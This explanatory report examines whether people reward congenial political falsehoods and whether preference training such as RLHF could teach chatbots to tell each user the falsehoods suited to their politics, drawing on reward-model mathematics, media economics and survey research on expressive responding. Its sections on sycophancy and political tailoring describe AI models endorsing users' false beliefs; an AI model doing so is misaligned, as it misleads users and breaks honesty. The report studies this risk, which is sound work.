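# Demand for congenial political falsehoods and its effect on language models trained on human preferences

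## What congenial falsehoods are and how people's judgements train language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn partly from human judgements. People compare or rate the models' answers, and developers then adjust the models to produce more of what people rated highly. Economists and political scientists have long argued that people judge political claims partly by whether the claims suit their own side. Training on human judgements might therefore teach a language model to tell each user the political falsehoods that user would like to hear. This concern depends on several separate claims about people, data and training, any of which could be wrong.

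For example, a user who dislikes a former president might mistakenly believe that unemployment rose during that president's term, when official figures show that it fell from 6% to 5%. The user asks a chatbot why unemployment went up so much, and the chatbot shows two answers and asks the user to pick the better one. The first answer accepts the premise and lists policies that might have caused job losses. The second cites the official figures to show that the rate fell, and suggests why the period may have felt worse than it was.

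Real voters hold beliefs of this kind. YouGov's *Unemployment Viewed Through Partisan Eyes* (2012) reports a poll from the last year of Barack Obama's first term as US president. Unemployment was falling at the time, but fewer than a third of Republican voters said it had dropped. 85% of Republicans correctly thought the rate was higher than on the day Obama took office, while 62% of Democratic voters wrongly thought it was lower.

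### Congenial claims, falsehoods and demand

A congenial claim is one that suits the political side or prior belief of the person judging it, whether or not it is true. The Republicans who said in 2012 that unemployment had risen since the inauguration held a congenial belief that was also correct. A congenial falsehood is a congenial claim that is false, like the Democrats' belief that the rate had gone down. The same claim can be congenial to one person and not to another, but whether it is false doesn't depend on who judges it. Because congenial claims can be true, a study that finds people prefer them doesn't show that people prefer congenial falsehoods. To show that, a study has to test what people do when the congenial claim is false and a true alternative is available.

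Demand means whatever people reward with high ratings, shares, attention or money. The term comes from media economics. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) separates supply-side bias, which comes from journalists, editors and owners, from demand-side bias, which arises when an outlet earns more by catering to its customers. A user who picks a false answer because they believe it is accurate adds as much to the demand for it as a user who knows it is false. The perceptions that voters report also mix real views with declarations of loyalty, according to Good Authority's *Trump supporters vastly overestimate unemployment and they blame politicians for it*.

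Only a factual claim can be a falsehood. "Unemployment rose during the term" is factual, since anyone can look up the figures. "The president handled the economy badly" is an opinion, so an answer that repeats it to one of the president's critics contains no falsehood. But much catering falls between falsehood and opinion. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine a rise in US unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs a headline about recession fears, reports 200,000 more people out of work and quotes an economist who blames the administration. Another announces a turnaround, mentions a rise of just 0.2 percentage points and quotes a market strategist who finds the news encouraging. Neither story contains a false statement. Mullainathan and Shleifer call this slanting, and a chatbot could please both camps in the same way without making a factual error. A study that counts only false statements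 will therefore miss some catering, but counting every difference in wording would include many that are harmless.

Sycophancy usually means a language model's tendency to endorse a user's view because the user holds it, even against the evidence. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measure it by taking prompts that convey a false belief, scoring each response from 0 to 1 for how strongly it endorses that belief, and averaging the scores. The belief may be explicit or implied by the framing, as when a user asks why unemployment went up so much. They exclude mistakes that the model would have made without any hint of the user's view. They note that other researchers also use the word for emotional validation, undeserved praise and a general reluctance to push back.

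Politeness is different from congenial falsehood. The second answer in the example could open by granting that many people had a hard time in those years and still be entirely correct. A fixed slant, meaning a political lean that a model shows to all users alike, is also different. If a model told everyone that unemployment rose, the user in the example would get the same falsehood and might like it just as much, but the user's politics would not have affected the answer. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to keep the question the same and change the person asking, for instance by adding a line in which the user professes to admire the president. If the content of the answer changes with the user's stated or inferred politics, that is political tailoring. Tailoring can be innocent, as when two users get different true facts about the same term in office. It is troubling when the answers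 contradict each other on the facts.

### How ratings become training

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of documents to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The raw version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3, which had further training, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

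That further training has several stages. Developers first give the model example conversations to imitate. They then use preference training to adjust the model so that its responses score higher on human preferences. The best-known version of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

To train language models on people's judgements, developers collect preference data. They sample two or more responses to a prompt, and a person records which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred the second answer. Developers like comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between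 two answers than to write a good one. Some developers use finer scales, with five or eight steps from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, though they commonly reduce the result to a winner and a loser before training. Many also collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single responses from people using a live product. This report calls such ratings author-coupled feedback, because the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. An independent rater, by contrast, judges responses to a prompt someone else wrote.

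Lambert stresses that the chosen response in a comparison is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

No one can pay people to judge every response that a model generates during training, so developers build a substitute judge. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the reward r, for a given prompt and response. Developers fit it to the preference data with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

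P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each an even chance of winning. A response with a one-point lead has a 73% chance, and one with a two-point lead has an 88% chance. Adding ten to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another. Fitting infers the rewards from people's choices. If 70% of raters prefer response a to response b, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85. Each pair adds a penalty of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and fitting tries to minimise the total. The penalty is 0.31 when the reward model already puts the chosen response one point ahead, and 1.31 when it puts that response one point behind. A pair may have only one human judgement, so the reward model has to learn which features winning responses tend to share and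 use them to score responses that nobody has judged.

The formula has no term for truth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward as representing whatever aspects of a response the annotator uses to judge it. Accuracy affects the reward only to the extent that it influences people's choices.

In the last step the language model generates responses to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers put a brake on this. Liu and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

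average reward − τ × KL(new model, reference model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from that of a reference model, usually the one from before this step. The number τ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Without a penalty, the language model tends to drift towards responses that aren't good but score well because of flaws in the reward model. Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, with the same objective.

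Preference training makes up a smaller part of a model's training than it did when ChatGPT came out. Developers now put a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether mathematics or code is correct. They also have other AI models make many of the comparisons, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the mix behind the latest systems. But preference training is still the main tool for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, helpfulness and how to handle a user who has got something wrong. What raters like matters much more for how a model handles a user's false premise than for whether it gives the right unemployment rate, which can be checked against a table.

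### Why anyone would reward a congenial claim

The user in the example might pick the first answer simply because it is pleasant to read that one was right. Mullainathan and Shleifer built a model of the news business on this taste. A reader believes that some quantity, say the change in unemployment, equals b. A newspaper receives the data d, adds a slant s and prints n = d + s. Leaving out the price of the paper and simplifying the symbols, the reader's satisfaction is

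u − c·s² − k·(n − b)²

where u is the basic value of having a newspaper, c is the reader's dislike of slanting and k is the taste for confirmation. For a reader with no such taste (k = 0), the best newspaper is the one that prints the data. For any other reader, the ideal slant covers a fraction k/(c + k) of the distance between the data and the belief. Say the reader thinks that unemployment rose by one point when it fell by one point, and gives the two concerns equal weight. This reader's favourite newspaper reports no change at all. Even here, then, people don't want the whole falsehood. They want a compromise, and how bad a compromise depends on how much they mind the slanting.

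In this model, competition does not stop newspapers from slanting the news. If all readers share a belief, rival newspapers still slant towards it but charge less. If readers disagree, as they do about presidents, the newspapers divide the market between them and slant towards the extremes, although someone who read them all could piece together an unbiased picture. Unlike a newspaper, which has to print one edition for all its buyers, a chatbot produces a new answer for each user, and nothing in the technology forces a compromise between a president's critics and admirers.

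Congenial claims also serve social purposes. Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby (2020), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood*, argue that people in group conflicts use beliefs to show whose side they are on, and that a falsehood can do this better than a truth. Accepting an evident truth reveals little about a person because anyone can do it, whereas hardly anyone outside the group would assert something that lacks evidence and that the other side will condemn. They offer this as theory for others to test and say they do not supply firm evidence. *Rational reasons for irrational beliefs* takes a similar view, treating falsehoods as loyalty tests and also as a way to gain prestige or disparage rivals. *Truth, Lies, and Social Ties* (2024) reaches a related result from weaker assumptions, using an economic model in which people who share news to display their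 worldview can end up sharing false stories more often than factual ones. Under some conditions, so can people who only want to look competent.

*Tribalism and tribulations* (2023) provides some field evidence on what happens to people who don't go along with their group. It tracked interactions among 51,537 pairs of Twitter users over two periods. INSEAD Knowledge's summary, *The Social Costs of Not Sharing Fake News*, describes a forced choice between spreading misinformation and social exclusion. But signalling loyalty requires an audience, and Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, the write-up of a podcast interview, raises the objection that other people can't see a belief as they can see a peacock's tail. They can see a post on social media, but only the company that runs a chatbot sees a thumbs-up in a private chat. Loyalty should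 therefore explain more of what people share than of how they rate chatbots, unless the habit of siding with one's party carries over into private.

Even a person who cares only about accuracy may favour congenial claims. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) consider a reader who doesn't know how good a source is and has only prior beliefs to judge it by. This reader has good reason to think better of a source that reports what they already expected.

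Suppose a reader is 80% sure of a claim, and a source is equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin toss. In 100 such cases, the reader should expect the 50 reliable sources to confirm the claim 40 times and deny it 10 times, and the 50 coin-toss sources to confirm it 25 times and deny it 25 times. Reliable sources therefore account for 40 of the 65 confirmations and 10 of the 35 denials, so the reader should think the source reliable with probability 62% after a congenial report and 29% after an uncongenial one.

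The reader's calculation is correct, and its result is the same whether the claim is true or false. If the claim is false, the reader has marked down a source for being right. The effect grows with the reader's confidence. A reader with no opinion leaves both kinds of source at 50%, while one who is 95% sure gives 66% after agreement and 9% after disagreement. The gap widens when the reader sees two contradictory answers side by side, as chatbot raters often do. If the answers come from separate sources of the kind just described, a reader who is 80% sure should put the congenial source at 53% and the other at 13%. A rater who is told to pick the more accurate answer, and does so to the best of their knowledge, would therefore pick the congenial one.

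This reader can still learn, because the uncongenial report lowers confidence in the claim from 80% to 57%, and a second independent denial would take it below half. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less slanting where customers get independent evidence about what happened. Where customers don't, firms that want to look competent shade their reports towards what customers already believe, which can leave everyone in the market worse off.

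Readers who enjoy confirmation and readers who infer quality from agreement both subscribe to like-minded newspapers, so subscriptions alone can't distinguish them. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) separated the two motives with an experiment in *The Demand for News*. They showed American voters what an official report had found and which of its findings the Boston Herald had printed, so that the voters could see whether the newspaper had left out facts that favoured one party. Then they offered a newsletter with the newspaper's articles. Voters on both sides rated a selective newspaper as less accurate, even when the selection favoured their own party. If they had wanted only accuracy, selective reporting in either direction should have reduced demand, but it clearly did so only when it favoured the other party. Slant towards their own party did not noticeably increase subscriptions either,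 which suggests that accuracy also mattered, and the paper's estimates give roughly equal weight to the desire for accuracy and the desire for confirmation. The experiment tested demand for a newsletter rather than a chatbot's answers, but the result makes it hard to attribute the demand entirely to honest inference or entirely to enjoyment of confirmation.

After seeing the official unemployment figures, a rater who chose the first answer by inference should switch to the second, but a rater who chose it because they enjoyed it may well stay with it.

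Four conditions must hold for chatbots to end up giving partisans the falsehoods they favour. First, people must reward congenial falsehoods when they judge chatbot answers, and not only in surveys or on social media. Second, this preference must appear in the data that developers actually use, despite paid raters, written guidelines and later filtering. Third, training must amplify it, which requires a reward tilt, meaning a higher average reward for agreeing with a user's false belief than for correcting it. Fourth, the finished model's falsehoods must vary with the user's party, so that a critic of the president gets an answer in which unemployment rose and an admirer gets one in which it fell.

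## Whether partisans believe the false answers they give in surveys

The Democrats who told YouGov in 2012 that unemployment was lower than when Barack Obama took office may have believed it. They may instead have known it was false, or not known either way, and picked the answer that favoured their president. Political scientists call it expressive responding when people give survey answers more partisan than their underlying perceptions, meaning the experiences, news stories and impressions they remember. Much of the evidence that people favour congenial claims comes from surveys, so if most of those answers are insincere, the demand for congenial falsehoods might largely disappear once people have a reason to get the facts right.

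There are two explanations for expressive responding. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, emphasise cheerleading, in which people knowingly misreport their beliefs because they enjoy supporting their party, much as sports fans insist that their team has the better players. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, also describe a less deliberate process called congenial inference. Few people know the unemployment rate. A Democrat asked to state it under a Republican president may reason that it must be high because Republicans are in charge. Or she may search her memory and stop at the first evidence that it is high, such as a friend who lost a job. She isn't lying, and would call the answer her best guess.

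A partisan cheerleader knows the truth and withholds it. Someone making a congenial inference answers without working out what is true, though with more effort she might have remembered other friends who found work easily. Both processes make survey answers too partisan, so a researcher who wants to know what voters have noticed about the economy can largely ignore the distinction. It is much more important for predicting what the same people do elsewhere. A person who reasons lazily in a survey probably also does so when comparing two chatbot answers, and will sincerely think the congenial one more accurate. A cheerleader who chose that answer would be rewarding something he knows to be false.

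### Six ways to look for insincerity

The political scientist Matthew Graham told Dolan (2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*) that surveys clearly exaggerate partisan bias at times, but that researchers don't really understand why. Graham's review of the field in the *American Political Science Review* covers six methods, each of which can go wrong in its own way.

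The most popular way to test whether partisans believe their false answers is to offer a random group of respondents money for correct ones. Payment gives people who knowingly answer falsely to support their party a reason to stop, and it gives people who answer without much thought a reason to think harder. Either effect should narrow the gap between the parties' answers, so a narrower gap doesn't reveal which one occurred. Paid respondents may also look the answers up. Researchers try to prevent this with time limits and to detect it with questions so obscure that hardly anyone could know the answer. Some avoid the problem by asking people to predict figures that nobody has published yet. Respondents may also give whatever answer they expect the researcher to count as correct. For example, a Republican who thinks the official unemployment rate is made up can still give that figure to earn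 the money.

Asking people to answer honestly or accurately costs nothing and gives them little reason to look up answers or guess the researcher's opinion. But a request may not sway partisans who are determined to support their party with answers they know are false, so unchanged answers are only weak evidence that people believe them.

Another method is based on the idea that people answer the question they wish they had been asked. A diner who had terrible food and excellent service may call the service terrible if the restaurant asks only about service. Similarly, partisans tend to label opinions they share as facts, but do so less if they can first say whether they agree. However, the extra question can also change sincere respondents' answers by bringing new considerations to mind or clarifying what the researcher wanted to know.

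In a list experiment, respondents see several statements and report only how many they agree with. A random half also see the statement of interest. If the average count is 2.1 without it and 2.4 with it, about 30% of people agree with it, though no respondent has had to say so directly. This should remove the pressure to look loyal in front of others, but it may do less to reduce the private pleasure of taking one's party's side. The other statements can also affect answers by suggesting ideas to respondents or revealing the list's purpose.

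The clearest evidence of cheerleading comes from a survey question whose correct answer was plainly visible. After Donald Trump's press secretary claimed that the 2017 inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, showed 1,388 American adults a photograph of the crowd at Obama's 2009 inauguration and one of the visibly smaller crowd at Trump's. Half the respondents were asked which photograph came from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters got it wrong, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of nonvoters. Many of those errors could be honest guesses. The other half were asked only which photograph had more people in it, and 15% of Trump voters chose the one with the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters. Grouped by party, about 15% of Republicans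 and 4% of Democrats chose it.

According to a replication record for Schaffner and Luks's *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), Ross and Levy repeated the experiment in 2023 and again found the effect, though it was smaller. So some people do misreport on purpose. If nonvoters' 3% is the normal rate of carelessness, about 12% of Trump voters gave the wrong answer to show support for him, while 85% described the photographs correctly. The method works only for a belief so implausible that no one could sincerely hold it, and researchers have so far applied it only to the inauguration crowds. Few political falsehoods are that implausible, and many, such as false claims about the unemployment rate, can't be checked by looking at a photograph.

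The last method compares answers with outside records. After postal voting became a partisan controversy in 2020, Shino, Smith and Uribe asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. Many Republicans said they voted in person when their records showed they usually voted by mail. Some may have forgotten, so Graham re-analysed the data using only people who had voted the same way in four elections.

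### What small payments do to the gap

Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment in a national online survey in October 2008, with 419 Democrats and Republicans. Participants had 20 seconds to answer each of twelve factual questions. A random half learned that each correct answer would earn them an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. The researchers estimated that each entry was worth about 17 cents. They scored answers from 0, the most favourable to Republicans, to 1, the most favourable to Democrats. On the eight questions with a clear partisan gap, the average difference between the parties was 0.118 without the incentive and 0.053 with it, a 55% reduction.

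The remaining 45% need not be belief, and a simple model shows why. Let p be the probability a respondent gives to the party-friendly answer being right, c the pleasure of giving that answer and I the payment for a correct one. The respondent gives the party-friendly answer when

c ≥ (1 + I) × (1 − 2p)

where the 1 in the first bracket is the value of answering honestly. Someone who thinks the party-friendly answer has a 30% chance of being right will give it without payment if c is at least 0.4. A payment of I = 1 raises that threshold to 0.8, so everyone with the same doubts and a c between the two figures switches to the other answer. But for someone who thinks both answers equally likely, p is 0.5 and the right-hand side is zero whatever the payment. Siding with the party costs this person nothing, and no payment for correct answers will stop it.

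The second experiment, in 2012, was designed to reach such people and involved 795 partisans from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The gap was 0.145 among participants who received a flat fee and 0.058 among those who could earn between 10 cents and a dollar per correct answer. Another group was also paid for correct answers but could earn a fifth to a third as much by choosing "don't know". They chose it for 48% of their answers, and their gap was 0.028, about 80% smaller than in the flat-fee group.

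Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, think researchers have overrated the evidence for insincerity, and they object to this comparison. The flat-fee group had no "don't know" option. In the other group, participants who would sincerely have guessed along party lines could choose "don't know" for a smaller, guaranteed payment, and Bullock and colleagues scored that answer as neutral between the parties. If the people who chose "don't know" would otherwise have been as partisan as everyone else, scoring 48% of answers as neutral would by itself reduce a gap of 0.058 to 0.030, which is almost the gap Bullock and colleagues measured. The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of cheerleading. It is better evidence of ignorance, since participants chose "don't know" 46% of the time even when it paid only a fifth as much as a correct answer.

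Malka and Adelman also report a later test with a single question, about the change in unemployment during Obama's first term. The two parties' answers were 36.6% of the scale apart without payment and 23.4% apart when respondents were paid for correct answers. Payment narrowed the gap even on a contested topic, but most of it remained.

Prior and colleagues asked nationally representative samples in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president, about topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of gas. They measured bias as how often people erred in the direction that suited their party minus how often they erred in the other direction. Bias was 11.5 percentage points without payment and 6.1 points when respondents could earn $1 or $2 per correct answer.

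In 2008 they also told some respondents, instead of offering them money, that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important to the research. Bias was 9.9 points with neither the message nor payment, 3.8 points with payment and 3.4 points with the message. Cheerleaders could ignore the message without losing money, so this result fits more easily with the explanation that respondents hadn't been trying very hard. However, Bullock and colleagues tested a similar appeal and found no significant reduction in the gap.

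Prior and colleagues also found signs that naming a politician makes the bias harder to remove. When the questions mentioned President Bush, the effect of money and message fell by about half and was no longer distinguishable from chance, but the study was too small to establish that the two versions differed. Users who ask chatbots about a president's record will often name the president.

Payment reduced party-line answers more reliably than it increased correct ones. If many respondents had been hiding the truth, payment should have made their answers much more accurate. But the share of correct answers rose only from 32.3% to 36.5% in Prior and colleagues' studies, and Malka and Adelman note that payment did not make answers more accurate in Bullock and colleagues' experiments.

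### Forty-four studies together

Graham reanalysed the raw data from 44 American studies in 25 articles and preprints, with about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. Using the same method for every study avoids a common weakness of literature reviews, which have to compare results that different researchers calculated differently. The data cover 242 combinations of study and question, and 52 treatments meant to reduce expressive responding.

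In the control groups, Democrats and Republicans were on average about 19% of the answer scale apart. Treatment reduced the gap by a quarter, to about 14%. The gap shrank in 39 of the 48 individual estimates, and 20 of those reductions were statistically significant. Although researchers had mostly chosen questions on which they suspected partisan bias, the average Democratic and Republican answers had a correlation of 0.81 across questions, which rose to 0.86 with treatment. Graham concludes that expressive responding is a modest part of partisan bias, which is itself a modest part of what people believe.

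Across 23 treatments, payment for correct answers reduced partisan bias by about 6% of the scale, or roughly a third of the gap. Requests and pledges reduced it by about 2%, as did asking the unasked question, though only one of five articles on the latter gave consistent evidence. List experiments found no reduction, either together or in any single study. Direct comparisons don't settle whether payment works because it is a stronger motive. Three experiments assigned some people to payment and others to a request. Payment did no better in two of them, but much better in the third, which concerned news headlines. The two experiments that varied the size of the payment did not give convincing evidence that more money has more effect.

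Both explanations of expressive responding predict that strong partisans should do it most, one because they enjoy cheering more and the other because their loyalties should distort their reasoning more. These data don't clearly support that prediction. Treatment reduced the gap by 3.2% of the scale among people who only lean towards a party, 4.1% among weak partisans and 4.9% among strong ones, but the difference between leaners and strong partisans was not statistically significant. Strong partisans were also further apart to begin with. As a share of the original gap, the reduction was largest among weak partisans, at 27%, compared with 21% among strong partisans and 17% among leaners.

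Graham found no sign that educated people respond more expressively, even though expressive responding requires knowing which answer favors which party. The estimates leaned slightly the other way. Some individual studies had suggested that educated people do respond more expressively. Malka and Adelman report that in the crowd-photograph study, the gap between Trump and Clinton voters was 25 points among people with a college education and 9 points among those without one. Prior and colleagues likewise found that payment and appeals worked mainly on people who knew a lot about politics. Graham's pooled result should be a better guide to the general pattern, but it leaves researchers without a well-supported account of who responds expressively, or why.

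Results also varied widely around the average, with strong evidence of expressive responding for economic conditions, guns and immigration, and weak evidence for COVID-19. Graham warns against reading much into this ranking because 29 of the 44 studies cover only one topic, so differences between topics may reflect differences in methods or years. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, note that researchers have paid little attention to whether liberals and conservatives differ in expressive responding, or whether the meaning of a reported belief changes over time.

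### The case for taking answers at face value

Malka and Adelman mainly object that the early experiments asked about matters few people argue over, such as the cost of servicing the national debt. Payment shrank partisan gaps that were already small. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, chose more contentious topics, including whether scientists agree that humans cause global warming and whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Most of the partisan gaps were between 30 and 50 percentage points without payment, and payment reduced them by about a third.

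Malka and Adelman treat a third of the gap as disappointing compared with the 55% and 60% in Bullock and colleagues' experiments. But a third matches the average effect of payment in Graham's data, and because this gap is so large, a third of it is at least ten points. Insincerity on contentious topics looks smaller as a share of the gap but not in absolute terms, as far as results on different scales can be compared. The sceptics have a stronger case about the rest of the gap, which is very large.

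Peterson and Iyengar also let people search for information before answering, and payment did not change which sources Democrats and Republicans preferred. If payment had made people reason more fairly, they might have consulted a wider range of sources. Graham reads this as a hint that payment had mostly removed deliberate misreporting.

*Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* reports a July 2020 survey about the origins, risks and consequences of COVID-19. According to Malka and Adelman, the partisan gaps on the five questions were 50, 39, 35, 18 and 0 points, and paying 25 cents or a dollar per correct answer did not reduce them. Peterson cautioned in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* that gaps might still shrink on topics where being wrong has worse consequences for people.

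Allcott and colleagues reached a similar result that spring, when they asked Americans to predict the number of COVID-19 cases. Democrats expected more cases than Republicans did, and paying respondents for accuracy did not narrow the difference. Phone location data showed that people in counties that voted Republican also did less social distancing, which suggests that the survey answers reflected real beliefs. However, paying the same respondents for accuracy greatly reduced the partisan gap in their predictions of how many people would approve of Trump's handling of the pandemic.

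Berinsky (2018), whose experiments Malka and Adelman also describe, asked people whether Obama is a Muslim and whether people in the federal government knew about the 9/11 attacks in advance. He tried several ways other than payment to get sincere answers, but none changed the share of people who endorsed the rumour that suited their party. These results are weaker evidence of sincere belief than they seem, because requests for honesty usually have small effects even where payment changes answers. But paying for correct answers would be a poor test here, since people who believe such rumours don't accept the researcher's authority on what is correct.

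Within months of Trump's victory in the 2024 election, Democrats went from much more positive about the economy than Republicans to much more negative. Observers had taken smaller reversals after earlier elections as proof that survey answers are exaggerated, since hardly anyone's real view of the economy should change so conveniently. Graham tested this in April and May 2025 by asking more than 2,800 adults to predict unreleased official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation, and offering a random group $2 for each correct prediction. Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats without the offer and 0.38 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

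The offer of payment made people try harder. Dolan reports that they spent longer on the questions and were more likely to leave the survey page, apparently to look things up. But the thoughts they wrote down before answering and the conclusions they reached were much like those of unpaid respondents. Partisans seem to have sincerely disagreed about the state of the economy.

A study from almost the same weeks found contrary evidence. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, surveyed about 1,000 people in September 2024 and about 1,000 in March 2025, half of them from the first round. They asked participants to forecast inflation over the next year. Some received a fixed fee, and others could earn up to $10 a year later if their forecasts were accurate. The chance to earn money for accuracy reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' forecasts by about 70%, and Rholes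 and Wabitsch attribute most of the disagreement to cheap talk.

Both studies recruited people through Prolific, an online survey platform, so the sample is unlikely to explain the contrast, but the question may. In March 2025, Democrats who weren't paid for accuracy predicted average inflation of 11.62%, while Republicans predicted that prices would fall by 2.12%. Averages that far apart suggest that some people weren't giving a considered forecast, so paying for accuracy could change the answers a lot. Graham found that answers about inflation were less stable than others, and that predictions of economic growth better reflected people's general view of the economy. Rholes and Wabitsch's paper, which is also a preliminary version, is a good reason not to treat Graham's result as a rule for all economic questions, but it doesn't overturn an average from 44 studies.

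### From survey answers to ratings

On average, about three-quarters of the measured gap between partisans' answers remains after attempts to remove insincerity, and about two-thirds remains when respondents are paid for correct answers. Much of the reward that people give to congenial claims may therefore be sincere, and asking raters to be honest can do little to change ratings that are already sincere.

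A sincere answer may still be weakly held, however. If respondents still give a false answer when offered money for a correct one, this shows only that they had no better answer to give for that amount. As *Partisan Bias in Surveys* notes, political scientists widely recognise that people construct many survey answers on the spot. *Measuring Misperceptions* goes further and treats wrong answers given with low or middling certainty as close to blind guesses. The people who accepted a few cents to say "don't know" were presumably this unsure. When developers record only which of two responses a rater preferred, a faint hunch counts as much as certainty.

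The part of the gap that payment removes also matters. Malka and Adelman argue that people who cheer for their party in a survey are likely to act on the same loyalties outside it. They cite a finding by Bullock and colleagues that, among unpaid respondents, a one-standard-deviation difference in factual answers went with a 22-point difference in the likelihood of supporting Obama in the 2008 election, compared with 13 points among paid respondents. The unpaid answers, cheering included, predicted political choices better. Someone who presses thumbs-up in a chat usually isn't paid for accuracy either, so the gap measured without payment is probably the better guide to what such users reward.

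An experiment by Robbett and Matthews (2018) suggests that the partisan gap in answers depends on how much one person's answer counts. Some participants earned money if they answered a political question correctly on their own, and others only if a majority of their group voted for the correct answer. Democrats and Republicans were about 5 percentage points apart when they answered alone and about 13 points apart when they voted. Voters were also 12 points less likely than those answering alone to give a correct answer that was awkward for their party. People can give the answer they prefer when voting because one vote rarely decides the outcome, and one rating has even less influence on a reward model trained on many.

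## Why people share and choose congenial political news

Sharing a political story on social media brings it more readers, much as pressing thumbs-up in a chat rewards an answer. Both take a second, and neither person gains anything by being right. The main difference is that sharing is public. A Democrat may share a damaging story about a Republican senator because she believes it, because her friends will enjoy it, or because she wants the senator to lose. If people share mostly to please their friends, sharing is a poor guide to how they rate a chatbot in private. But they probably rate chatbots in much the same way if they share whatever suits their side without stopping to think.

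### Ammunition against the other side

*Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared people's survey answers with their activity on Twitter. YouGov recruited about 2,300 American users in the winter of 2018–19 and asked about their party, feelings towards both parties, political knowledge and tendency to reason rather than go with their gut. With the users' permission, the researchers then collected 2.7 million of their tweets and matched the links in them against lists of news sites.

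False news was a small part of what these people shared. *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*, which three of the researchers wrote for Brookings, reports that 85,344 of the 2.7 million tweets linked to national news sites. Of those links, 3,269 (about 4%) led to sites with a history of publishing false stories, an average of 1.4 links per user.

The best predictor of sharing from these sites was dislike of the opposing party. Political knowledge, media literacy and careful reasoning had no significant relationship with sharing, though they should have if people shared false stories because they couldn't recognise them. Dislike of the opposing party also predicted how much people shared from mainstream outlets. People who shared false stories therefore seem to have wanted news that made the other side look bad, just as other partisans did. Osmundsen and colleagues also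 found some evidence that people shared false stories out of a wish to disrupt society in general, but the evidence for partisan hostility was stronger.

Republicans shared more false news than Democrats did. The researchers think supporters of both parties wanted bad news about the other side but had different stories to choose from. They scored the tone of more than 500,000 headlines and found that centrist and pro-Democratic outlets wrote more negatively about Republican politicians than about Democratic ones. Mainstream pro-Republican outlets were about equally negative towards both. Only the pro-Republican sites that published false stories were consistently harsher on Democrats. Democrats could therefore find bad news about Republicans in a reputable newspaper, while Republicans who wanted coverage that was consistently harsher on Democrats had to turn to sites that published false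 stories. The researchers add that the mainstream coverage may simply have reflected events during an unusual presidency.

If this explanation is right, the amount of falsehood that partisans share depends heavily on what else is available. People who want stories to use against the other side will share true ones when there are enough of them. A chatbot can write a congenial answer to almost any question, and when the user's side has a good case, that answer can also be true. The problem arises when the congenial answer differs from the true one, as with the user who asks why unemployment rose when it had actually fallen.

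The study is correlational, and Osmundsen told Dolan (2021, *New study suggests that people share fake news on Twitter*) that the team was reluctant to make strong causal claims. People who hate the other party may follow accounts that post more false stories, which would give them more chances to pass one on. The researchers also classified websites rather than individual articles, so some of the 3,269 links may have led to accurate reports. They couldn't tell from a link whether the person who posted it believed the story.

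Marie and Petersen (2025) conclude that a key driver of partisan sharing is the belief that one's audience has the same politics. Their paper, *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, combines a field study of 1,308 people on Twitter and two online experiments with 1,735 and 1,637 participants. People rating a chatbot have no audience, so this motive may not apply to them.

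### Sharing without asking whether it is true

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, think most people who share false stories would rather not share them. In their first study, about 1,000 Americans saw 36 posts taken from social media. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and within each half, equal numbers suited Democrats and Republicans. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and the others said whether they would consider sharing it.

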